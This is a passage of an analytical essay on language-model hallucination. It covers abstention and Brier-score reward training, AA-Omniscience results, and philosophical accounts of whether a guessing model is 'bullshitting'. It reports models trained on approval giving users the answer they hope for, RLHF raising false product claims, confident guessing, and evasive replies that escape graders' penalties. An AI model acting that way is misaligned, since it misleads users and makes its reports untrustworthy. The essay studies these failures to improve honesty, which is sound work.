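| Trivia | 71.6% | 67.9% | 27.1% | 8.6% | 23.5% |
| Biomedicine | 55.8% | 57.7% | 43.9% | 9.5% | 32.8% |
| Multiple-choice science | 81.7% | 80.0% | 18.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

Abstaining accounted for about nine tenths of the drop in errors on web-search questions and nearly all of the drop on biomedical questions, which the model had not trained on. Abstention carried over less well to multiple-choice science questions, where the options make a guess look plausible and there were fewer errors to remove.

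The remedy has a drawback that Gao and colleagues don't discuss at length. When only one of the model's answers in a group is right and the rest are wrong, their rule restores the incentive to guess that accuracy grading creates. That may be why their model still made more errors on web-search questions than a version trained with the plain three-way reward (16.7% against 11.5%), though it also gave more right answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, avoids such a sharp cutoff by increasing the reward for abstaining as the model's chance of getting the question right falls. Both methods estimate that chance from samples, and *REIN* (2026) warns that failing on every sample doesn't show that the knowledge is absent from the model's parameters.

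### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that is 30% sure of a date can be more useful than one that says nothing, provided it states the 30%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really holds.

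Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 30% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it gives the same answer but overstates its confidence at 95%, it scores nearly 1 when right and −0.90 when wrong, for an average of −0.33.

With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it is certain is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The added point for a right answer prevents this. A model that states its true confidence earns *p*² on average, where *p* is its chance of being right, so the most likely answer always earns the most. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not prevent the problem. The honest 30% guess would average −0.31, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

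Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared the new reward with an ordinary reward for correctness. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| | Right, trained task | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
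|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for the ordinary reward are consistent with a model that gives 100% confidence for every answer. It was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error was 37%, exactly the share of answers it got wrong. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50), but the probabilities it assigned to the words in those answers separated them fairly well (0.72). The model contained information about its own reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect, which is close to what the indifference reading predicts.

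Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

This training hardly changed how many answers were wrong, but it changed how much confidence the model reports in them. A wrong date marked "10% confident" no longer counts as a hallucination, but a reader who ignores the number is just as badly misled. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

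### Reasoning models that don't stop

Most training for reasoning still rewards correctness alone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects abstention, using more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog who was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state her weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A reply that points out the problem or expresses uncertainty counts as an abstention.

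Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, their specialities, and often invented missing information. Both had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. To isolate that effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages and declined after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

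The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. This evidence needs caution because one of the two models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise itself whether or not anything was wrong, and counting doubts in the reasoning produced more false alarms. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it is not.

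Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the reward more directly. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, one of the models declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

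They then repeated the training after altering a tenth of the problems so that nobody could solve them, for instance by deleting a key number. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. The same model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" The latter figure was 9% under ordinary training, and it rose even though all the model's training had been in mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, and by up to 10 on one small set of contest problems.

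The transfer from mathematics to factual questions is less impressive than it looks. Nobody can answer the question about aliens, so a model can decline it without detecting a gap in its own knowledge. The only answerable questions Shi and colleagues tested were in mathematics, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to almost anything else would have scored just as well.

Human participants also struggled with unanswerable mathematics questions in an exploratory experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), recognising them less well than answerable ones. The paper's main finding is that rewarding models for shorter reasoning improves abstention. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' observation that giving one model more room to reason raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

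### Knowledge and restraint in the leading models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, scores finished models by the three-way rule. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions that a model failed to get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each got 39% right, but had hallucination rates (the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly) of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, although their measured knowledge was the same.

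Two successive versions of Google's Gemini provide something close to a natural experiment. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy when it came out and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 points in the next version. Accuracy barely changed, going from 56% to 55% on Artificial Analysis' board. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%, and nearly all of that drop became abstentions or partial answers. Google may have changed many things between the versions, so this is weaker evidence about rewards than Wei and colleagues' experiment, but the pattern is the same in a large commercial model.

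In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for both net score and accuracy, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models rank first for low hallucination rate. The table's limits and shares of right and wrong answers follow from the published scores and rankings. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tested on the original version, so their results are comparable only with each other.

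| Model | Test version | Net score | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at most 64 | at most 66% | at most 4% | at least 33% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | at most 60% |

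Models that know more don't necessarily show more restraint when they don't know an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 knows the most, but when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, though it gets fewer questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so restraint evidently doesn't require much knowledge.

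Anthropic's position has also reversed. At the launch in 2025, Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, but the lead now rests on how much its model knows. A high hallucination rate can partly be a side effect of learning, though. Once a model has learned the easy facts, the remaining questions are ones on which it may be confidently mistaken, and a willingness to abstain helps least with those.

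The choice between these models depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Fable 5.2 scores higher when a wrong answer loses one point. If a wrong answer lost nine points, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon would probably score much higher. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its main ranking of models, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under that weighting, a model that gets 60% of questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly benefits from a further guess only if its confidence is above about 77%. Kalai and colleagues asked for this sort of change to mainstream benchmarks.

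### What a better reward leaves undone

These rewards give a model no reason to abstain when it confidently holds a misconception, and confidence estimates learned on one kind of question are less accurate on others. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error was 0.03 on the trained task and 0.21 on other tasks. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

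These methods also need an answer key, or at least questions deliberately made unanswerable, because training can't penalise a wrong answer unless someone can tell that it is wrong. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews six of the methods, including the three-way reward, and finds that none deals with judgements that have no formal answer, such as whether the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion.

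Whether a model that abstains is showing concern for truth depends partly on how selectively it abstains. An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to copy "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had failed. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Llama trained this way abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, a harmful habit given that it had solved 83% of them beforehand. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 3% of the same problems and solved 85%. On CRAG it abstained on 24% of all questions, but on 84.5% of those that almost no version of the model could answer.

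The three-way reward therefore made the model's decision to answer depend on how likely it was to be right, rather than just teaching it to say "I don't know" more often. This counts against indifference to truth, but it is not evidence that the model has a motive to be truthful. The model abstained when that was likely to earn more reward, and changing the penalty for wrong answers changed when it abstained.

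Part of what models learn may also be a general tendency to decline. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal patterns partly overlap when models abstain because a question is ambiguous, they lack the knowledge, or a request is harmful. It also cites Son and colleagues, who found that strengthening either the pattern for missing knowledge or the pattern for harmful requests increased unnecessary refusals by a similar amount.

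## Whether a model rewarded for guessing is indifferent to truth

The bullshit account and the rewarded-guessing account both use a student as an example. Hicks, Humphries and Slater begin their list of Frankfurt's bullshitters with a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination by comparing models to students who bluff in exams. If both students are doing the same thing, the rewarded-guessing account explains how a model becomes a bullshitter rather than refuting the bullshit account.

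The resemblance is only partial. The student who hasn't done the reading wants to make an impression, so any claim that sounds informed will do. A student taking a multiple-choice exam gets no credit for sounding informed, so she has to use what she knows to pick the option most likely to be right. Essay exams fall in between, since an examiner may reward fluent prose as well as correct facts.

Caring about truth can mean wanting one's answers to be right, or wanting one's expressed confidence to match one's evidence. People who want one usually want the other, so we seldom need to specify which is missing when we call someone "indifferent to truth". Training can separate the two, because a grader can reward right answers regardless of how confidently they are expressed.

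### One birthday under five rewards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an obscure colleague's birthday and hopes it is 3 July, because she has booked a restaurant for that evening. The model gives 14 October a probability of 30% and 14 November 20%, based on scraps of information in its training text. It spreads the other 50% evenly over the remaining 363 days, so 3 July gets about 0.14%. Assume these probabilities are well calibrated. The table shows the reply that each kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly.

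| What the training rewards | Reply | Does the date follow the model's evidence? | Does the confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | A date drawn from the model's probabilities | Loosely | No |
| Right answers | "14 October" | Yes | No |
| Right answers, with a one-point penalty for errors | "I don't know" | No date given | Yes |
| Right answers and a good Brier score | "14 October, but I'm only 30% sure" | Yes | Yes |
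| Approval from someone who can't check | "3 July" | No | No |

A base model that draws its dates from these probabilities is right about 13% of the time (0.3² + 0.2², plus a negligible amount for the other days). A model that maximises accuracy always says 14 October and is right 30% of the time. Grading by accuracy therefore makes the choice of date depend more closely on the model's evidence than pretraining did. But the model would say "14 October" in the same words whether that date's probability was 99% or 1%.

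Training on approval can remove both concerns. A rater who can't check the date and is glad to keep her booking will prefer the answer "3 July". Such training removed much of both concerns in the shop chatbot, although the chatbot still claimed a feature more often when the product had it.

Training on the Brier score alone would secure honest confidence but not right answers.

Models' actual guesses often resemble the accuracy row of the table. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. All three invented a title and gave a wrong year, but the titles suited a machine-learning researcher and the years were 2002, 2005 and 2007. The models evidently used the information they had, but their wording did not distinguish his field, which they had grounds for, from the details they made up.

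### Whether the guesser is bullshitting

A guesser that follows its evidence only because right answers earn points may still be concerned with truth. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, gives good reasons not to require that truth be valued for its own sake. He imagines a student who answers correctly but cares more about the grade than the truth, and a scientist who checks his theories scrupulously because only a true one will win him a Nobel Prize. It would be strange to call either a bullshitter. The requirement would also make almost every liar a bullshitter, since people rarely lie out of love for falsehood.

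The charge of indifference to truth fits a guessing model's confidence better than its choice of date. Whitcomb's *Bullshit Questions* describes how someone can bullshit by implication. Someone remarks that Billy is a good philosophy student, and after a long pause a teacher replies only that his penmanship is good. The reply implies that Billy is bad at philosophy, and it is bullshit by implication if the teacher doesn't care whether that is true, even if the teacher does care whether his penmanship is good. A model that answers only "14 October" likewise implies that it knows the date. Grading by accuracy rewards the model for getting the date right but not for making that implication true.

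The same answer would not carry that implication in an exam. *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions* (Gaszczyk, 2023) distinguishes exam questions from ordinary inquiries, which people are supposed to make only if they lack the answer. An examiner already knows the answer and expects some guessing, so a student's wrong guess misleads nobody. The user who asks for a birthday doesn't know the date and takes the reply as information. Kalai and colleagues point out that students can tell whether they are taking an exam and adjust how much they guess. A model that learned to answer from exams may keep guessing in conversations where guessing misleads people.

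Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, defines bullshit as carelessness about the evidence for what one says, whatever one's intentions. In an example he takes from Stokke, Lisa is excited about a fishing trip and exclaims that the fishing at the lake is outstanding, though she has no idea whether it is. She isn't indifferent to the truth, since she badly wants the fishing to be good, but many people would still say she is bullshitting.

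Briciu adds that how much evidence a speaker needs depends on the subject and on the standards in force. Confidence thresholds make this requirement precise. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. A guess made with 30% confidence is fine in a pub quiz, where everyone knows the rules, but reckless when stating the capacity limit on a lift sign. By this standard, "14 October" is careless in an ordinary conversation but not in a test whose instructions ask for a best guess.

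The definition suits language models because it doesn't require them to have intentions. But it also covers honest people with bad evidence. One of Briciu's examples is a parent who reads misinformation online, sincerely believes it, and tells others that vaccines cause autism. A model that overestimates its reliability would also count as bullshitting under this definition, although its problem is a competence gap. Separating that gap from indifference requires a narrower definition.

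### Bullshit from speakers who care about truth

Thomas Carson argued in 2016 that some bullshitters take great care to say only true things. Cova quotes his example of a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support abortion rights. When someone asks whether she would nominate supporters of *Roe v. Wade* to the Supreme Court, she doesn't answer the question but says, truthfully, that many factors matter and that the court needs outstanding people.

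A chatbot can do this too, and the usual remedies for hallucination might encourage it. If a grader penalises false statements but treats an evasive reply like an honest "I don't know", a model loses nothing by being evasive. The MASK benchmark scores replies this way. Concern for the truth of each sentence is therefore not enough, because a user also needs to know when the model has no answer or is withholding one.

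Stokke and Fallis changed Frankfurt's account in 2017 to cover Carson's politician. On the definition Cova quotes, someone is bullshitting if she answers a question without being concerned either that her evidence suggests the answer is true or that it suggests the answer is false. The birthday guesser is a borderline case. Its evidence favours 14 October over every other date but also suggests that 14 October is probably wrong. The guesser isn't bullshitting if favouring a date counts as suggesting it is true. If the evidence has to make the date more likely than not, the guesser is bullshitting whenever its confidence is below 50%, which is also when a one-point penalty would make it abstain.

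Cova thinks the definition is too broad. A philosophy student who wants to pass might give the interpretation his teacher favours without caring whether it is correct, and Cova finds it odd to call this bullshitting. The student resembles a model trained on approval, but his teacher asked the question to see whether he had learned the material and can find that out from his answer, whereas a user who gets the answer she was hoping for learns nothing about the birthday.

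Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explore another test, under which a speaker is not "guided by the truth" if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed it or not. For example, Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. She is lying, but she would have made the same claim to sell the umbrella even if she had believed it, so by this test she is also bullshitting. Jerry lies to get out of a dinner invitation by claiming that he is eating with his mother. If he had really had those plans, he would have mentioned them because they were real, so his reasons would have been different.

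The shop chatbot's case, which involves microwave ovens, is close to Louise's. Liang and colleagues changed the product list to test whether the chatbot would make the same claim if its belief changed, and after RLHF it often did. They could not observe its reasons in the same way, so the experiment covers only half of the test. The possible overlap between lying and bullshitting also matters for MASK, because a model that recognises its own statement as false may still have made it without regard for truth.

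The accuracy-trained guesser does better on this test, because it would have answered "14 November" if it had assigned that date a higher probability. A completely blind guess is harder to classify. A model that assigns the same probability to each of 365 dates and answers "1 January" gives an answer it represents as almost certainly false. Philosophers usually define lying as asserting what one believes to be false, so this answer would be closer to a lie than to bullshit, unless a guess isn't an assertion. These definitions assume that speakers believe or disbelieve what they say, so they fit awkwardly when a speaker has only a spread of probabilities.

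Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* concentrates on a kind of bullshit found in academic writing, which it treats as separate from the everyday kind that Frankfurt described. Text is bullshit of this kind if it is so unclear that nobody could make it clear, whatever the speaker's state of mind. An honest person can read such text, believe it and repeat it. One sign of it is that inserting a "not" makes the statement no more or less plausible. Invented birthdays are not bullshit of this kind, because "He was born on 3 July" is clear and, without further information, "he was not born on 3 July" is far more plausible.

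Cohen notes that "bullshitter" can mean someone who aims at bullshit or someone who merely tends to produce it, just as a weedkiller kills weeds without intending anything. A language model could be a bullshitter in the second sense. Calling it one would then describe what it tends to produce and leave open what, if anything, it is trying to do.

### Whether there is one speaker

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a single speaker that may or may not care about truth. On the role-play account, it is not a single speaker, because a language model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, and its answers come from whichever character the prompt and the post-training have set up. Asking whether the model itself cares about truth is then something of a category mistake, since that concern would belong to the character.

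Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour with the unknown Michael Batkin fits the role-play account well. The model had equally little information about him in both settings, but it named a sport when completing plain text and declined to answer in a chat. Only the chat set up a character who admits ignorance. On this account, a false answer could come from a character who is mistaken, lying or making things up. The answer alone seldom shows which, so it reveals little about the underlying model's values.

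Liang and colleagues take the opposite view and treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They attribute to a system an "effective belief" (how it internally represents reality) and an "effective intent" (the outcomes it prioritises). They count a false answer as an honest mistake if it follows from an inaccurate belief, and as bullshit if the system disregards its belief. Landes writes of language models that "There's nothing there to do the caring." That may be so, but it applies equally to a model that says "14 October" and one that says "3 July", while effective belief and effective intent at least distinguish the two.

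A defender of the role-play account can reply that Liang and colleagues measured the model's belief while it was playing a different role. It made its claims as an oven salesman but answered a quiz question with a 1 or a 2 to show its belief, so the gap between claim and belief might be a difference between two characters. This reply has some support, because RLHF increased bullshit much less outside the sales setting. But it still increased bullshit somewhat in other settings, so the salesman character can't explain all of the change.

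How widely a model disregards its evidence seems more important than whether to call that disposition intent. A different prompt may solve the problem if it occurs in only one role. But if the model disregards its evidence in every role in which people use it, they have good reason to treat the disregard as the model's own, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology.

### Designers, graders, users and writers

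The indifference might lie with a model's designers rather than the model. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu defined the bullshit of language models by the intent of their designers and insisted that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, in a 2023 article for the magazine *Undark*. If they are right, a false birthday from a model can be evidence only of the company's values, because the model has none.

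Even that inference is weak, because a company can want honest answers and fail to get them, or want something else more, and a wrong date from its model doesn't show which is true. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI still released o4-mini, which almost never declined to answer.

Whitcomb argues that someone who asks a question can be as indifferent to truth as someone who answers, which could apply to the people who set a model's tests. His examples include a student who asks whether Descartes was a sceptic only to repeat the reply in an exam, and wouldn't mind if it were wrong. The makers of accuracy benchmarks differ from this student because they want right answers, but their scores don't measure whether the model had grounds for its confidence.

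Kalai and colleagues observe that developers often use accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, although its makers did not intend this. Training can therefore leave confidence out of account without anyone intending it or being indifferent to confidence, because a company competes on a number that omits it. A false answer then reflects a learned policy about when to guess, and that policy should change when the scoring does. It did change in TruthRL, so a learned policy explains a confident guess better than any attitude towards truth does.

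Hicks, Humphries and Slater call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" partly because of its users' attitude to truth. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT doesn't much care whether it is true, and wants the teacher to think an attentive person wrote it. A false statement in the essay then reflects the student's values. The user's attitude can't explain the wrong birthday, because the woman with the restaurant booking wants to know the real date.

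The indifference might instead come from the human text models learn from. People write a great deal of bullshit, and Frankfurt held that it remains bullshit when someone else repeats it. A model that repeats an advertiser's slogan might resemble Cohen's honest reader, who passes on bullshit without any disregard for truth, and its false statement would then be evidence of the advertiser's indifference rather than its own.

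When a model gives a birthday that nobody ever wrote down, it can't have copied the date, but it may have copied the confident tone. Most people who write down a birthday know it, and people who don't know it seldom write to say so, so honest writers produce text full of confident dates. A model that imitates their tone without their knowledge will sound sure when it has no reason to be, even if every writer it learned from cared about the truth.

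### Learning from a false answer

Landes imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he really did. If he says three hours, he must have slept longer. If he is bullshitting instead, and picked three because it sounds low, we can't learn anything about his sleep from the number. A guess from a model trained for accuracy is more informative than that. Even if "14 October" turns out to be wrong, it was the best date to check first. The mistake shows that the model answers when it is unsure, but not that it puts anything ahead of being right.

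The approval-trained model's answer, "3 July", is mainly evidence of what the user seemed to want. It also gives her a reason to distrust the model on other subjects where her hopes are obvious and she can't check the reply. If "values" means the outcomes a system prioritises, as in Liang and colleagues' concept of effective intent, this model prioritises pleasing the user over telling her the truth.

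She can't identify either model from one reply, because "3 July" could also be a blind guess or a mistake in the training text. A researcher could test what the answer depends on by changing one thing at a time. If the answer changes when the user books the restaurant for a different day, it depends on her hopes. If it changes when the prompt includes a document that points to another date, it depends at least partly on evidence. If the model abstains once the prompt states a penalty for errors, its uncertainty can affect its answer, but ordinary conversation gave it too little reason to abstain.
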